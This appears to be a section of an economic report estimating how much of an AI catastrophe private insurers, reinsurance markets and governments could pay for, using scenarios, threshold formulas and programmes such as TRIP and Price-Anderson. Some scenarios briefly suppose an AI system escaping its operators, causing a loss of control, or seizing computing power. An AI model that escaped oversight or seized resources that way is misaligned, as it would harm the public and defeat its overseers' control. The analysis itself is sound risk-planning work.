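For a software attack, the low estimate comes from the payments comparison and the high one from the cloud and malware scenarios. The middle estimate is slightly below the 7% for attacks on an operating system because the 7% leaves out indirect losses. The middle and high estimates apply to attacks that cost up to about $200 billion. For an attack that cost trillions, the low estimate is best because most of the loss would fall on people and businesses with no cyber insurance. NotPetya's 30% is too high for a new attack because insurers have since removed much of the silent cover that paid for NotPetya losses.

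An outage at an AI developer would resemble a cloud outage, for which insurers might pay about 15% of the loss. The middle estimate for an AI outage is half that, because some policies may not treat an AI developer as a covered supplier. The share could fall to 1% if insurers excluded failures at model developers. It would be higher if the model gave bad advice instead of going offline, because most claims would then be for liability.

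The pandemic estimates can be compared with COVID-19, which cost property and liability insurers $40 billion and American life insurers an extra $34 billion, together about 0.5% of the lost output. The low estimate assumes that newer exclusions would leave insurers paying little besides life insurance claims. The high estimate would fit a pandemic that reduced output by $13.6 trillion and killed four million Americans of all ages. Those deaths would cost life insurers about $240 billion.

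No past event is a good measure of mass liability claims over AI. The next table multiplies together rough guesses for each obstacle to payment.

| Part of the loss | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| For which someone is legally liable | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Of that, owed by parties with liability insurance | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Of that, not excluded | 30% | 70% | 95% |
| Of that, within policy limits | 60% | 80% | 90% |
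| Insured share of the whole loss | 3% | 21% | 62% |

The low and middle cases differ mainly in how many insurers adopt the AI exclusions and how broadly courts interpret them. The low case would also fit a disaster in which the developer owed most of the damages, because it has only a few hundred million dollars of cover.

Insurers would treat a limited loss of control over an AI system like a cyberattack, so the estimated share of losses they would cover is just as high. A larger loss of control that disabled power grids for weeks would fall under the infrastructure exclusion, and insurers might pay very little.

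If insurers paid 0.5% of the loss, the $3.5 trillion attack on the payments system would cost them about $18 billion, and the $13.6 trillion pandemic would cost them $68 billion. A $500 billion wave of liability claims would cost them $100 billion at the middle estimate, although the total economic loss would be only a seventh as large as in the payments attack.

Insurers could therefore survive a multi-trillion-dollar AI catastrophe mainly because they had not covered it. If they had insured 20% of the losses from the payments attack, they would owe $700 billion, more than half the capital of US property-casualty insurers. AI exclusions would also protect them. If the exclusions helped reduce the insured share of the $500 billion liability wave from 20% to 3%, insurers would save $85 billion, and that cost would fall on the companies that used the faulty model or the people it harmed.

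## The severity at which private insurance runs out

If a wave of AI liability claims cost $1.5 trillion and insurers had covered 20% of it, they would owe $300 billion. Some would fail, and their customers would go partly unpaid. If a pandemic cost the same amount, insurers would owe only about $8 billion, because they cover so little of what a pandemic costs. The loss at which private insurance runs out therefore depends on the kind of disaster and on what people mean by running out.

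### Three meanings of exceeding capacity

Suppose an AI disaster costs the economy $1 trillion and insurers owe $120 billion of it. Insurers would probably stop selling cover for AI losses, or charge much more for it, even though most had enough money to carry on. A few would owe more than they had and leave a few billion dollars of claims unpaid. People and businesses that had no insurance for their losses would bear the other $880 billion.

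The three outcomes have different remedies, although people describe all of them as a loss too big for insurers. More capital would reduce the unpaid claims and might bring insurers back to the market, but it would not cover the $880 billion, because nobody had bought insurance for it.

Warnings that AI losses could exceed what private insurance can cover often don't specify whether insurers would fail to pay claims or refuse to sell cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that an AI catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer's capital and strain reinsurers, which is a concern about unpaid claims. Trout and colleagues class losses above $50 billion as "societal-scale" and nearly uninsurable by private markets. But Hurricane Ian caused $54 billion of insured losses, so a shortage of capital can't be the main obstacle at that level. Their argument makes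 more sense as a prediction that insurers will refuse to sell cover, since AI losses could hit many customers at once.

According to a September 2026 study by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics, extreme cyber accumulation by definition exceeds what the private sector can carry (reported in Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re: Extreme Cyber Accumulation Is Too Big For Private Capital*). This is clearly true of the total loss from an attack that costs the world trillions of dollars, but much less clearly true of the small part that insurers would owe.

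### The threshold formula

The economic loss at which insurers would owe all the money available to them is

L* = K / s

where K is the capital that one event can use and s is the insured share. If s is 10%, a disaster has to cost $3 trillion before insurers owe $300 billion.

| Capital one event can use (K) | L* if 50% is insured | L* if 10% is insured | L* if 2% is insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $600 billion | $3 trillion | $15 trillion |
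| $600 billion | $1.2 trillion | $6 trillion | $30 trillion |
| $1.3 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $13 trillion | $65 trillion |

A K of $300 billion is a reasonable starting point for the United States. Desjardins and Dionne estimate that American insurers would leave about $40 billion unpaid after a catastrophe of that size, so failures become a serious problem at roughly that point. The last row assumes a loss that uses up all the capital of US property-casualty insurers, which no real event could do. A K of $115 billion, Gallagher Re's estimate of what would move property prices, is better for finding the loss at which insurers would start to withdraw cover. If 20% of the loss is insured, L* is then $575 billion.

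Doubling K has the same effect on L* as halving s, but s is much more uncertain. The values of K above range from $115 billion to $1.3 trillion, a factor of 11. Estimates of the insured share, s, range from 3% to 60% for liability claims alone, a factor of 20, and the range across all AI disasters is far wider. Reading policies to narrow the range of s would therefore improve an estimate of L* more than measuring capital more precisely.

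The formula also treats s as fixed, although the insured share usually falls as losses grow, because policies have limits and larger disasters reach more people without insurance. At the shares estimated earlier, a $200 billion software attack would cost insurers $10 billion (5%), while a $3.5 trillion attack on the payments system would cost them about $18 billion (0.5%). At a share of 0.5%, an attack would have to cost $60 trillion, about half a year of the world's output, to produce $300 billion of claims. A cyberattack on its own is therefore very unlikely to exhaust the general insurance industry.

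An AI disaster could also reduce K by lowering share prices. US insurers hold very roughly $450 billion of shares in companies outside their own groups, so if prices fell by 30%, they would lose about $135 billion before they paid any claims.

### A ladder of insured losses

The next table shows the probable effects of insured losses of different sizes. The third column assumes that the 20 large reinsurers S&P Global follows would pay half the loss, as they might after a cyberattack. The last column is based on Desjardins and Dionne's estimates and assumes that US insurers bear the whole loss, so it overstates what would go unpaid if foreign companies shared the cost.

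| Insured loss | Prices and cover | Large reinsurers, if they paid half | Claims unpaid in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Little change outside cyber insurance | Well within a year's catastrophe budget | Almost none |
| $50 billion | More AI exclusions, perhaps dearer reinsurance | Slightly more than a year's catastrophe budget | Less than $2 billion |
| $115 billion | Property prices rise, AI cover becomes scarce | Most of a year's profits | A few billion dollars |
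| $300 billion | Sharp rises in many kinds of insurance | Twice a year's profits, so capital falls | About $40 billion |
| $600 billion | Shortages of ordinary business cover | Some reinsurers probably fail | About $170 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | Little new cover without government help | More than they could pay | Probably over half the loss |

Losses as large as those in the bottom half of this table have never occurred, so the price effects listed there are guesses. The unpaid amount in the last row is an extrapolation from Desjardins and Dionne's figures, well beyond the $600 billion where their table ends.

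The table below gives the economic loss that would produce each insured loss, using the insured shares estimated earlier. The 60% column uses the high estimate for liability, and the other columns use the middle estimates.

| Insured loss | Liability claims, 60% insured | Liability claims, 20% insured | Shared AI failure, 7% insured | Pandemic, 0.5% insured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $17 billion | $50 billion | $140 billion | $2 trillion |
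| $50 billion | $83 billion | $250 billion | $710 billion | $10 trillion |
| $115 billion | $190 billion | $575 billion | $1.6 trillion | $23 trillion |
| $300 billion | $500 billion | $1.5 trillion | $4.3 trillion | $60 trillion |
| $600 billion | $1 trillion | $3 trillion | $8.6 trillion | $120 trillion |
| $1.3 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $6.5 trillion | $19 trillion | $260 trillion |

#### Losses up to $50 billion

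Insurers now treat a $10 billion disaster as routine. By mid-2026 they had gone five quarters without a natural disaster that cost them more than $10 billion, according to Global Reinsurance, and competition had pushed prices down. Artemis' *At least $115bn to $125bn of cat losses needed* (2026) reports that property catastrophe reinsurance prices fell 15 to 25% at the January and April renewals. Liability claims totaling $50 billion over a faulty AI model could cost insurers $10 billion, and most customers with other kinds of insurance would not notice.

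The investment bank Jefferies thinks Hurricane Ian, a $50 billion insured loss, led to the high reinsurance prices of 2023, according to a summary of its analysis in Reinsurance News. Rising interest rates had already cut reinsurers' capital when Ian struck. Jefferies now thinks it would take a disaster of about $100 billion, particularly one in Florida, to change the market fundamentally.

#### From $115 billion to $300 billion

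Other estimates are close to Gallagher Re's range of $115 billion to $125 billion in losses from one event or several. Analysts at the German bank Berenberg said in July 2026 that one $100 billion catastrophe might not bring back high prices (Willard, 2026, *$100bn event may not be enough to cause a hard market*). In November, when the year's insured catastrophe losses were already above $100 billion, Gallagher Re's Steve Bowen said that such a total no longer moved the market (Willard, 2026, *Insured catastrophe losses surpass $100bn in 2026*).

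All these estimates concern property insurance, and a smaller AI loss would probably be enough to make insurers withdraw cover for AI.

Insurers already face natural disasters that could cost them $300 billion. Swiss Re thinks a category 5 hurricane that hit Miami or Tampa Bay could cost them more than that in some scenarios (Evans, 2026, *Cat 5 Florida hurricanes could drive $300bn plus insurance market loss*). S&P Global expects 19 of its 20 reinsurers to keep their present scores for capital and earnings after a year of natural disasters so severe that it should occur only once in 250 years. The reinsurers have planned for such a year and limited how much capital they could lose in it. They have published no comparable estimate for AI.

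An AI disaster could reach this level if liability claims cost $500 billion and insurers owed 60% of them. Both figures are at the high end of what seems plausible, and insurers would have years to pay.

#### From $600 billion upward

It is hard to find an AI disaster that would cost property-casualty insurers $600 billion. If a shared AI system failed and cut American output by a fifth for 30 days, the loss would be about $500 billion, of which insurers might pay $35 billion. For liability claims to cost insurers $600 billion, they would need to total at least $1 trillion, with very few exclusions in force.

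Life insurance could run out at a lower severity, because a pandemic that killed ten million Americans of all ages would cost life insurers about $600 billion. The unpaid amounts in the table do not apply to life insurers.

### The cyber market alone

Cyber insurers would pull back after far smaller losses. Modelling by Gallagher Re, Beazley and Munich Re, reported in Insurance Business, suggests that a single piece of malware could cost insurers a full year's premiums. If they normally kept 10% of premiums as profit, they would need ten years to earn that back.

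Using this year's cyber premiums of $16.4 billion as K gives much lower thresholds than before.

| Insured share of the attack | Economic loss that would use up a year's cyber premiums |
|---|---|
| 15% | $110 billion |
| 5% | $330 billion |
| 0.5% | $3.3 trillion |

The Lloyd's payments scenario, at $3.5 trillion, is just above the threshold in the last row. That attack could therefore badly disrupt the cyber insurance market while costing insurers less than 2% of US property-casualty capital. Most insurers would pay their claims and then reconsider whether to sell cyber insurance at all.

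The market could turn even sooner. Insurance Business' *Moderate cyber loss could shift pricing trajectory, Howden Re says* reports that the ten largest reinsurers supply about 87% of cyber reinsurance capacity. If three or four of them left, primary insurers would struggle to replace them. Gallagher Re estimates that insurers pass on about 39% of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, according to Global Finance (2026). That is less than the half or so cited earlier, but still a lot to replace.

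On the other hand, the market has spare capacity. The reinsurance broker Howden Re (2026) finds that supply has grown faster than demand, partly because insurers have found fewer new customers than they expected. Swiss Re says prices have fallen for four years in a row, though the decline slowed from 13% in 2025 to about 5% in 2026. Some insurers could therefore leave the market before customers had trouble finding cover. Howden Re also notes that no single factor explains past turns in the markets for property catastrophe and directors' liability insurance, so a large loss might not turn the market unless it coincided with poor profits or a fall in capital.

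No cyber event has yet tested the limits of private insurance. The 2017 WannaCry attack cost insurers $50 million to $60 million, according to Sellers, far less than even NotPetya did.

### Whether withdrawn cover could multiply the loss

Trout and colleagues give four reasons why $100 billion of direct damage could grow into several trillion dollars of lost US output over five years: insurers would suddenly withdraw cover, businesses would stop adopting AI, regulators would clamp down, and investors would pull their money out of AI companies.

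If "several trillion" means $3 trillion, the total would be 30 times the direct damage. The United States produces about $150 trillion of goods and services in five years, so to lose $3 trillion, output would have to be 2% lower on average for the whole period, which would be a severe and unusually long slump.

The September 11 attacks, which Trout and colleagues use as their main precedent, had a much smaller knock-on effect. The total loss was about 2.7 times the value of the lives and property destroyed. If an AI disaster had the same ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would mean a total loss of $270 billion.

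AI could do more harm this time because so much of the economy depends on it. Trout and colleagues put technology companies' planned spending on AI infrastructure at about $400 billion a year. If a disaster halved that spending for five years, it would remove $1 trillion, although some of that would have gone on imported chips and some would be spent elsewhere. They also report that since ChatGPT appeared, the leading AI companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If share prices fell by $10 trillion and households spent three cents less a year for each dollar they lost, spending would drop by another $300 billion a year. A loss of several trillion dollars is possible, but most of it would come from a collapse in AI investment and share prices.

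Withdrawn insurance would probably account for a small part of the $3 trillion. Trout's own company, which sells AI insurance, estimates that if insurers fail to support AI adoption, the United States will forgo about $200 billion of output over a decade. That is less than a tenth of $3 trillion, although the estimate is for a gradual loss, and a sudden withdrawal could do more harm in its first year.

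Businesses also use technology without insurance for it. Most small companies have no cyber policy, and spending on frontier AI more than tripled in 2025, when hardly any policies mentioned AI. Insurance matters more when someone requires it. A hospital might have to switch off an AI system that reads scans if its malpractice insurer excluded AI, and a supplier might lose a contract that required cover.

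Insurers could withdraw cover abruptly, because many have yet to decide how to treat AI losses. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study of insurers' regulatory filings by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, which found that most insurers neither exclude AI losses nor offer specific cover for them. After a disaster, many of these insurers might add exclusions as policies came up for renewal over the following year, as insurers did for terrorism after September 11.

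If the multiplier were large, it would barely change what insurers owed. Suppose they covered $20 billion of the $100 billion of direct damage. If the total loss grew to $3 trillion, insurers would still owe about $20 billion, and the insured share would fall from 20% to 0.7%.

### Whether capacity could grow

Insurers' capital can grow, and investors outside the industry have far more money. The table compares four ways to raise more capital. The figures for a developers' mutual and the institutional pool are rough illustrations.

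| Source of money | Likely scale | Cost of full collateral | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital raised after a disaster | Tens of billions of dollars in a year or two | None for a new reinsurer, 10 to 14% a year if raised through AI bonds | Too late to pay for the first disaster |
| AI catastrophe bonds | $350 million to $500 million at first, perhaps $5 billion later | 10 to 14% a year | Investors can't tell how likely a loss is |
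| Mutual owned by AI developers | About $20 billion after five years | About $2 billion a year, at a 10% cost of capital | One disaster could hurt every member |
| Institutional investors | $500 billion, if they put in 1% of a $50 trillion pool | $50 billion to $70 billion a year | Nobody would pay that much in premiums |

#### Capital raised after a disaster

New capital would help the market recover and can shorten a withdrawal of cover, but it would not pay old claims. An investor who founds a reinsurer after a disaster wants to earn high premiums on new policies and has no reason to take on the debts of failed companies. Investors might also avoid AI risks they could not price, as they avoided terrorism risk after September 11.

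Some in the industry hope to raise far more capital before a disaster. Aon's chief executive, Greg Case, has called for $1 trillion of new alternative capital within a decade (Sellers (2025), in *Insurers face tipping point as climate losses climb and capital strains deepen*). Alternative capital then totaled a little over $115 billion, so it would have to grow by about a quarter every year. It grew by 9% in the first half of 2026, which is close to that pace. But most of this money backs contracts for storms and earthquakes.

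#### AI catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers proposes that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds. It assumes that the bonds lose 2% of investors' money in an average year and that investors want four to six times that amount on top of that because the risk is new and uncertain, so the yearly cost would be 10 to 14% of the cover. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. The article suggests that regulation and growing confidence could raise the total to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

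Even $5 billion would add less than 2% to a K of $300 billion, but it would matter more to the developers. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025, so a share of a $5 billion market could multiply the amount a large developer can pay people it harms.

Full collateral makes larger amounts of coverage very expensive. Bonds covering $300 billion would cost $30 billion to $42 billion a year at rates of 10 to 14%, while expected losses would be only $6 billion.

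The 2% is also a guess. If developers paid 12% a year, investors would do well if the yearly chance of losing everything were 2%, but would lose money on average if it were 15%. Investors have no record of past AI disasters from which to judge which figure is closer. AI Frontiers proposes an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so that careless companies would pay more. Such an index could rank developers by safety without measuring how safe any of them is.

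Investors would also tend to lose money on these bonds just as their AI shares fell. Ordinary catastrophe bonds attract investors partly because an earthquake usually has little effect on the stock market. AI Frontiers suggests that buyers could bet against technology shares to offset the risk, but that would add to the cost.

The trigger for payment is also hard to define. A trigger based on court awards would match what the developer owed, but investors and victims might wait years for the courts to decide. A measurable event, such as an AI system seizing more than a set amount of computing power, would be quicker to establish but might not match the harm. The article also considers a trigger based on total industry-wide AI losses, which would weaken each developer's reason to be careful. It suggests that the money could move into escrow after a measurable event and be paid out once a court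 confirmed liability.

AI Frontiers argues that if the bonds failed to sell, that would suggest AI is riskier than developers or regulators assume. But the bonds might equally fail to sell because investors disliked the trigger or did not trust the information they had.

#### A mutual owned by developers

Trout and colleagues propose a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, through which frontier AI developers would insure each other against catastrophes. It would be modelled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American nuclear power companies own. They give no figure for its size. If technology companies paid in 1% of the $400 billion a year they plan to spend on AI infrastructure, the mutual would collect $4 billion a year and have $20 billion after five years without a claim.

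The members would understand the risk better than outside investors do, which partly answers the objection about pricing. They could also agree to pay more after a loss, so the first premiums would not have to be exactly right. Each would have a reason to check the others' safety practices, since it would share the cost of their mistakes. But they are competitors, so they might not want to show each other how their systems work.

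The mutual would have very few members, and the same disaster could hurt them all. If an accident at one company led customers to abandon AI, the others might be unable to pay what they had promised. They could avoid this by depositing the money in advance, but then $20 billion of cover would tie up $20 billion they could have spent on their own businesses. Trout and colleagues want traditional insurers and reinsurers to contribute expertise but don't expect them to supply most of the capital.

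#### Pension funds and other large investors

Pension funds and other institutions invest tens of trillions of dollars. One percent of a $50 trillion pool would be $500 billion, more than three times all the alternative capital in reinsurance today. *Interconnected systemic risks highlight need to expand ILS capacity* (Willard, 2026) reports that the Swiss Re Institute and London School of Economics study also points to a need for more money from outside investors.

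But investors supply this money only if somebody pays them for the risk. At the price AI Frontiers suggests, $500 billion of fully collateralised cover would cost $50 billion to $70 billion a year, three to four times what the world spends on cyber insurance. If businesses spent all their cyber premiums on this cover instead, they could buy only $117 billion to $164 billion of it. The price might fall if investors gained confidence in models of AI disasters, as they have for hurricanes. Until then, what customers will pay limits private cover for AI catastrophes much more than the world's supply of capital does.

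## What governments could pay

Governments have promised in law to share the cost of terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents, but no comparable promise covers AI disasters in general. They can also pay without a prior promise, as they did when COVID-19 closed businesses that weren't insured against it. The US government borrowed about $5 trillion during the pandemic and could probably do so again. At some point between $5 trillion and $20 trillion of borrowing, it might start to struggle to find lenders on terms it could afford. If a disaster cut world output by much more than a tenth in one year, governments would have trouble finding enough goods to buy and workers to hire.

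### The US terrorism programme

Congress set up the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002 to bring back the terrorism cover that insurers had withdrawn. Commercial property and liability insurers must offer the cover on much the same terms as for other causes of loss, although the law sets no price and customers can decline. In return, the federal government acts as their reinsurer and charges no premium. U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the steps, with the amounts for 2025:

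1. The Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security.
2. Insured losses from certified attacks must reach $200 million in a calendar year before any federal money flows.
3. Each insurer pays its own losses up to a deductible, which is 20% of the premiums it earned the year before from the kinds of insurance in the programme.
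4. Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%.
5. The programme stops at $100 billion of insured losses a year, counting both the insurers' part and the government's. Nobody has to pay claims beyond that unless Congress decides otherwise.

An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The Treasury would pay the other $400 million.

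How much the government pays toward a large loss depends on how many insurers share the loss. Based on 2024 premiums, all insurers' deductibles total about $64 billion. The table shows a $100 billion insured loss split across all insurers in proportion to their premiums, and the same loss split across a group of insurers that earns a tenth of the premiums.

| Who pays | Spread across all insurers, $ billion | Concentrated on a tenth of the market, $ billion |
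|---|---|---|
| Insurers, through deductibles | 64 | 6 |
| Insurers, 20% of the rest | 7 | 19 |
| Treasury, 80% of the rest | 29 | 75 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The Treasury then has to recover some of its money through a surcharge on all commercial policyholders. The amount depends on a threshold, which the U.S. Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025) puts at $58.7 billion. If insurers' own payments fall below the threshold, the Treasury must recover its spending up to the difference, and it may choose whether to recover the rest. In the concentrated case, insurers would pay about $25 billion, so the Treasury would have to recover $34 billion of its $75 billion. It collects $1.40 for every dollar it must recover, so for all but the largest attacks the programme resembles an expensive loan from taxpayers to policyholders.

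#### A test with data centres

Every year the Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists hijack a cargo plane loaded with fuel and blow it up over data centres in Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). The insurers estimated their combined losses at about $14.6 billion, including $12.9 billion in cyber claims and $1.6 billion for property damage and injured workers. The Treasury would pay $4.8 billion and recover all of it plus the 40% extra. These figures leave out small insurers and lawsuits.

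If the cloud provider failed for a week because of a faulty AI system rather than terrorism, the cyber claims might be similar, but insurers would have to pay them without federal help.

Insurers could easily pay $14.6 billion. But Carpenter and colleagues also cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants in which losses exceed $240 billion, well over twice the programme's cap.

#### Whether an AI disaster would qualify

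Under the law, certification depends more on a disaster's cause than on its size. The attack must be violent or dangerous to people, property or infrastructure, and do damage in the United States. "An individual or individuals" must also have committed it to coerce the public or influence the government.

| AI disaster | Could the Treasury certify it? |
|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to attack a cloud provider | Yes |
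| Criminals use AI to hold thousands of companies to ransom | Probably not, if they only want money |
| A hostile government's hackers attack the payments system | Perhaps, if they mean to coerce, but generally not as part of a war that Congress has declared |
| A developer releases a faulty model | No, because nobody meant to coerce anyone |
| An AI system escapes its operators and does damage | Probably not, because an AI system is not an individual |
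| Terrorists start a pandemic with AI's help | Yes, but few of the policies in the programme would pay, apart from workers' compensation |

Even after a certified attack, the federal government pays only towards insured losses. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion of output in the Lloyd's payments scenario. If insurers owed 0.5% of that, they would pay $5.5 billion, and the Treasury could reimburse at most part of it. A shop that lost a month's sales and had no cyber policy would get nothing from the programme. The programme also excludes professional liability insurance, which might pay when a doctor relies on a faulty AI model.

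The Treasury acknowledges that the variety of cyber losses complicates using the programme. FDD (2026), a Washington national security think tank, argues that terrorism is probably a small part of the cyber risk that companies insure against, and wants Congress to create a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses. American cyber policies in the Treasury's data have combined limits of $1.94 trillion, about one and a half times the capital of all US property-casualty insurers, although no plausible attack would use up every limit.

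The current terrorism insurance law expires at the end of 2027. On December 8, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Senate's bill to extend it to 2034 and sent it to the President (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*). Congress has let the programme lapse once, briefly, at the end of 2014. Insurers were still unwilling to carry terrorism risk without the government thirteen years after September 11. According to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (Senator Crapo's office, 2026), exclusions that insurers had already filed took effect automatically, so policyholders lost terrorism cover without notice.

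### Nuclear accidents and Britain's terrorism pool

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with nuclear accidents in three layers. Each plant's operator buys about $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every nuclear operator in the country contributes afterwards, up to a combined total that Trout and colleagues put at about $13 billion. Beyond that, the act commits Congress to consider further action but sets aside no money, so the third layer is much less certain than the first two.

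An AI scheme of the same size would help only with moderate disasters. Its $13.5 billion would pay 19% of the $70 billion in awards for 20,000 deaths from a faulty medical model, and less than 3% of $500 billion in liability claims. Nuclear accidents also happen at known places, while a defective AI model could harm businesses that, as Allen points out, no single regulator oversees.

Britain's terrorism pool, Pool Re, has no equivalent of the $100 billion American cap. Insurers set it up with the government in 1993, after Irish republican bombings in London led reinsurers to withdraw. They pay premiums into the pool, which has built up a fund of roughly £7 billion. If claims exhaust the fund, the British Treasury lends the pool whatever it needs, and the pool repays the loan from later premiums. In 2018 the government extended the scheme to physical damage from cyberattacks by terrorists.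 It could therefore cover an AI-assisted attack that blew up a chemical plant, but not one that only shut down the country's computers.

All three schemes depend on a narrow definition of the covered event to stay affordable. An AI disaster could easily fall outside all three definitions, and the government would have to decide afterwards whether to pay.

### What governments paid for COVID-19

The response to COVID-19 is the largest test of what governments can pay at short notice. By the autumn of 2021, the IMF had counted about $10.8 trillion of extra spending and tax relief worldwide, and another $6.1 trillion of loans, guarantees and investments in companies. Property and liability insurers paid about $40 billion, so the extra spending and tax relief alone came to about 270 times as much.

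The United States accounted for a large part of this. Congress approved $4.6 trillion, including cheques to households, higher unemployment benefits, and small-business loans that most borrowers never had to repay. Federal debt held by outside investors rose from 79% of GDP in September 2019 to about 100% a year later. The debt grew by about $5.5 trillion in two years.

Borrowing on this scale was easier then than it would be now, because interest rates were close to zero and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was buying government bonds. It bought about $3.3 trillion of them between March 2020 and early 2022, roughly half of what the government borrowed. Even so, the market for US government bonds stopped working normally in March 2020 and recovered only after the Federal Reserve began making very large purchases.

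Much of the cost came later. US inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, the highest in four decades, and it went higher in several European countries. Economists disagree about how much of this inflation the spending caused, since broken supply chains and Russia's invasion of Ukraine also pushed up prices. Central banks then raised interest rates sharply. The US federal government's yearly interest bill nearly tripled, from about $345 billion in 2020 to $970 billion in 2025.

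COVID-19 therefore shows that governments together can find more than $10 trillion within two years, at least when borrowing conditions are unusually good. People who received cheques could spend them because factories, farms and power stations mostly kept running.

### What a larger bill would do to public debt

The US government owes outside investors about $30 trillion, roughly what the country produces in a year. US public debt is about 125% of GDP by the IMF's broader measure, which includes state and local governments. The table adds the cost of an AI disaster to both measures. The fourth column shows the narrower measure if the disaster also made the economy 10% smaller, and the last column assumes that the government borrows at 4.5%.

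| Bill for the government | Federal debt, % of GDP | IMF measure, % of GDP | Federal debt if GDP falls by 10%, % of GDP | Extra interest each year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 125 | 111 | 0 |
| $1 trillion | 103 | 128 | 115 | 45 |
| $5 trillion | 117 | 142 | 130 | 225 |
| $15 trillion | 150 | 175 | 167 | 675 |

The government could absorb a $1 trillion bill with little strain, since it already borrows nearly twice that in an ordinary year. That sum would cover the uninsured part of the $500 billion wave of liability claims twice over. A $5 trillion bill would be about the size of the COVID-19 response, and a $15 trillion bill would be three times as large. Interest on $15 trillion would take about 13% of federal revenue, on top of the roughly 19% that interest already takes.

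A government would choose which losses to compensate, as Congress did in 2020, so its bill need not equal the economic loss. No government would pay families $14.2 million for each death in a pandemic, the value economists assign to it. The government also would not have to replace five years of lost output.

Smaller countries could pay much less. Hurricane Melissa did about $8.8 billion of damage to Jamaica in October 2025, or 41% of the country's annual GDP. Jamaica had prepared unusually well. It had cut its public debt from more than 140% of GDP in 2013 to a little over 60%, and its catastrophe bond paid out the full $150 million. But that payout covered less than 2% of the damage, and Jamaica turned to the IMF and development banks, which put together a package of up to $6.7 billion over three years.

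A $15 trillion bill equals half of US GDP. For Jamaica, a bill for half of GDP would be about $11 billion and would raise its debt to roughly 112% of GDP. That is below the US figure in the table, but Jamaica would find the debt much harder to bear because it borrows partly in dollars, which it cannot create. If an AI disaster struck every country at once, international lenders such as the IMF would also receive requests from all of them. The IMF can lend about $1 trillion in total, or about 7% of the $13.6 trillion loss in the Lloyd's pandemic scenario.

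### What lenders will finance

A government rarely repays its debt. It replaces old bonds with new ones, which works as long as investors expect the debt not to grow forever relative to the economy. To hold the ratio steady, the government needs a surplus, before interest, of

surplus = debt × (r − g) / (1 + g)

Here the surplus and the debt are percentages of GDP, r is the interest rate on the debt and g is the growth rate of the economy, both including inflation. The table shows the surplus the government would need if g were 4% a year.

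| Debt, % of GDP | Surplus needed at 4.5% interest, % of GDP | Surplus needed at 7% interest, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 150 | 0.7 | 4.3 |

The United States now runs a deficit of nearly 3% of GDP before interest. With debt at 150% of GDP and interest at 7%, it would have to raise taxes or cut spending by about 7% of GDP, or about $2 trillion a year. Investors who doubted that Congress would do this might demand still higher interest. This loss of confidence is a greater danger than the size of the bill, because it would raise the cost of the whole debt.

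This has not happened at any fixed level of debt. Greece could no longer borrow from investors in 2010, when its debt was about 130% of GDP. In 2022 Britain's plan for large unfunded tax cuts caused a bond market crisis, though its debt was only about 100% of GDP. Japan has owed more than 200% of GDP for years, mostly to its own citizens and central bank, and has always found lenders.

Investors usually buy US government bonds in a crisis, which lowers the government's borrowing costs just when it needs money. But an AI disaster might come with a collapse in the share prices of American technology companies, and foreigners hold a large part of the debt. A reasonable guess is that lenders would begin to limit the American response once the bill reached between $5 trillion and $20 trillion. Borrowing $5 trillion would raise federal debt to 117% of GDP, and borrowing $20 trillion would raise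 it to 167%. The limit could lie outside this range, since it depends on interest rates and on what investors think of Congress at the time.

### What is left to buy

If a country borrows in its own currency, its central bank can, as a last resort, create money and lend it to the government. But new money doesn't add food, electricity or nurses. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year at $1 each, and a disaster cuts production to 80. If the government makes up everyone's lost income with new money, people have $100 to spend on 80 units. If they spend it all, the price rises to $1.25, and they can still buy only 80 units.

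The government can decide who gets the 80 units, which may matter a great deal. It can tax people who are still earning and give the money to those whose employers have closed. But the country as a whole is a fifth poorer whatever the government does.

A country that suffers a disaster alone can escape this limit by importing. After the hurricane, Jamaica could buy roofing and hire electricians from abroad, and borrow from countries that had not been hit. If the disaster is worldwide, there is no undamaged country with goods to spare. Tax revenue also falls. A 20% fall in US output would reduce federal revenue by about $1 trillion a year at present tax rates, before any spending on relief.

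The harm from a fall in output depends on which goods and services are lost. British output fell by about a fifth in the spring of 2020, yet shops still had food, because most of the losses were in travel, restaurants and other things people could do without for a while. A much smaller fall could be worse if it came from failing power grids, since hospitals, water supplies and food shops all need electricity.

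Governments might start to reach this limit when the world loses roughly 10% to 30% of a year's output, or about $12 trillion to $36 trillion. In the Lloyd's pandemic scenario, the world loses $13.6 trillion over five years. If half of that fell in the first year, the loss would be about 6% of that year's output, which governments could manage, as they did in 2020. In the extreme version, the world loses $41.7 trillion. If half of that also fell in the first year, the loss would be about 17% of that year's output, which is within the range where more government money would mostly raise prices.

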